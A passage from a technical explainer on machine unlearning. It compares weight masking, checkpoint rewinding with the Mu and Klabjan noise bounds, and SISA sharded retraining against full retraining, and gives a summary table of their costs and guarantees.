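| CIFAR-100, retention-based mask | 76.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 75.3 | 74.6 | 49.7 |

On CIFAR-100, Ding and colleagues' mask brought forget-set accuracy within about one point of the retrained network's, but the attack still labelled far too many images "unseen". The random labels probably made the network less confident about those images than a retrained one would be. The method also reduced test accuracy by more than five points.

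Masking takes at most about 3% as long as retraining. It improves on plain fine-tuning, which supports the idea that fine-tuning fails because it leaves some weights in place. But the proof concerns weights set to zero in a linear model, so it gives no guarantee for random relabelling in a deep network.

### Rewinding training

An operator who saved the weights partway through training can return to them and continue training on only the retain set. If the staged version of the two-weight model is trained on the retained point first and the forgotten point second, the checkpoint between the two stages is (1, 0), which is exactly the retrained model. Rewinding therefore works best for recently learned data, which gradient ascent often removes slowly.

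If the model was trained on the forgotten point first, the checkpoint is (1.5, 1.5). Training on the retained point then moves it to (1, 1.5), the model the operator already had. Only a checkpoint saved before training on the forgotten point would help.

Mu and Klabjan study ordinary training, which takes T steps on batches from the whole data set in random order. To unlearn, the operator loads the checkpoint from s steps before the end, takes s steps on the retain set, and adds noise once. This always takes fewer steps than retraining because s is smaller than T.

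The amount of noise depends on how far the unlearned model could be from the retrained one. Mu and Klabjan assume that the loss has a maximum curvature K and that gradients are no longer than G within the region where the weights must stay. If the operator deletes m of n examples, the average distance is at most

2ηGm(T − s)/n for a convex loss

2Gm[(1 + ηK)ᵀ − (1 + ηK)ˢ]/(nK) for a non-convex loss

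If a model trains for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples and then unlearns ten of them over 900 steps, with G = K = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.002 for a convex loss and about 26 for a non-convex one. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.62 in the convex case and about 8,200 in the non-convex case. Noise that large would destroy any network, and repeating 900 of the 1,000 steps saves only 10% of the computation needed to retrain anyway.

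Even the convex figure is high, because the proof bounds only the average distance between the models. Mu and Klabjan divide that bound by δ to get a guarantee for nearly all runs, so the required noise grows quickly as δ gets smaller. For strongly convex losses, the number of unlearning steps can stay fixed no matter how long the original training was.

The main comparison of fine-tuning and rewinding used no noise, so the guarantee didn't apply. For a small network trained on hospital records, rewinding further brought the model closer to the retrained one and reduced performance only on the forgotten data. Fine-tuning moved it away from both the original and the retrained model. On ResNet-18, rewinding reduced performance on the forgotten faces but didn't bring the weights noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

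Each checkpoint takes as much storage as the model, which is about 44 megabytes for ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight, or 14 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. The operator also has to keep the checkpoint private, because it may have been trained on the data that someone wants deleted.

### Retraining only part of the system

SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids noise by training a separate model on each shard of the data. It can also add each shard's data to training in stages and save a checkpoint before each stage. To delete an example, the operator restarts training from the last checkpoint saved before that example was used.

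With 20 equal shards and no staged checkpoints, deleting one example takes 5% of the computation of full retraining, and deleting ten random examples takes about 40% on average. Keeping each person's data in one shard makes sense if the operator expects each person to withdraw all their data at once.

The operator has to choose SISA before training, and its guarantee of exact unlearning applies to the group of small models, not to a single model trained on all the data.

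The table compares these methods with full retraining. The last column gives the largest network in the tests described here.

| Method | What the operator needs | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Retain set | Exact | One full training run per request | Any the operator can afford to retrain |
| Sharded retraining | Retain set; sharded training from the start | Exact for the sharded system | 5% of full retraining per affected shard, with 20 shards | ResNet-18, 11 million weights |
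| Datamodel matching | Forget set; some retained data; attribution estimates | None | Short fine-tuning, after training 1,000 to 40,000 networks or running a faster attribution method | ResNet-18 |
| ReGUn | Forget and retain sets; held-out images | None | Short fine-tuning | Swin-T, 28 million weights |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Retain set | (ε, δ), compared with a retrained model given the same treatment | 56% to 94% of the passes needed for retraining in the cases above | 20,000 weights, or a small network on a frozen ResNet-18 |
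| Noise in blocks | Retain set; distance estimate | The same, if the distance estimate holds | Under 1.5 passes, after 20 calibration runs | ResNet-18 |
| Weight masking | Forget and retain sets | None | About 3% of retraining time | ResNet-18 |
| Rewinding | Retain set; saved checkpoint; limits on gradients and curvature for the guarantee | (ε, 2δ), but with impractical noise for deep networks | s of the T training steps, plus storage | ResNet-18, without noise |

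For a single request, full retraining takes less computation than estimating datamodels or doing 20 calibration runs. Those methods can save computation only if the operator reuses this preparation for many requests, and their published tests don't yet show how well it works after a long series of deletions.
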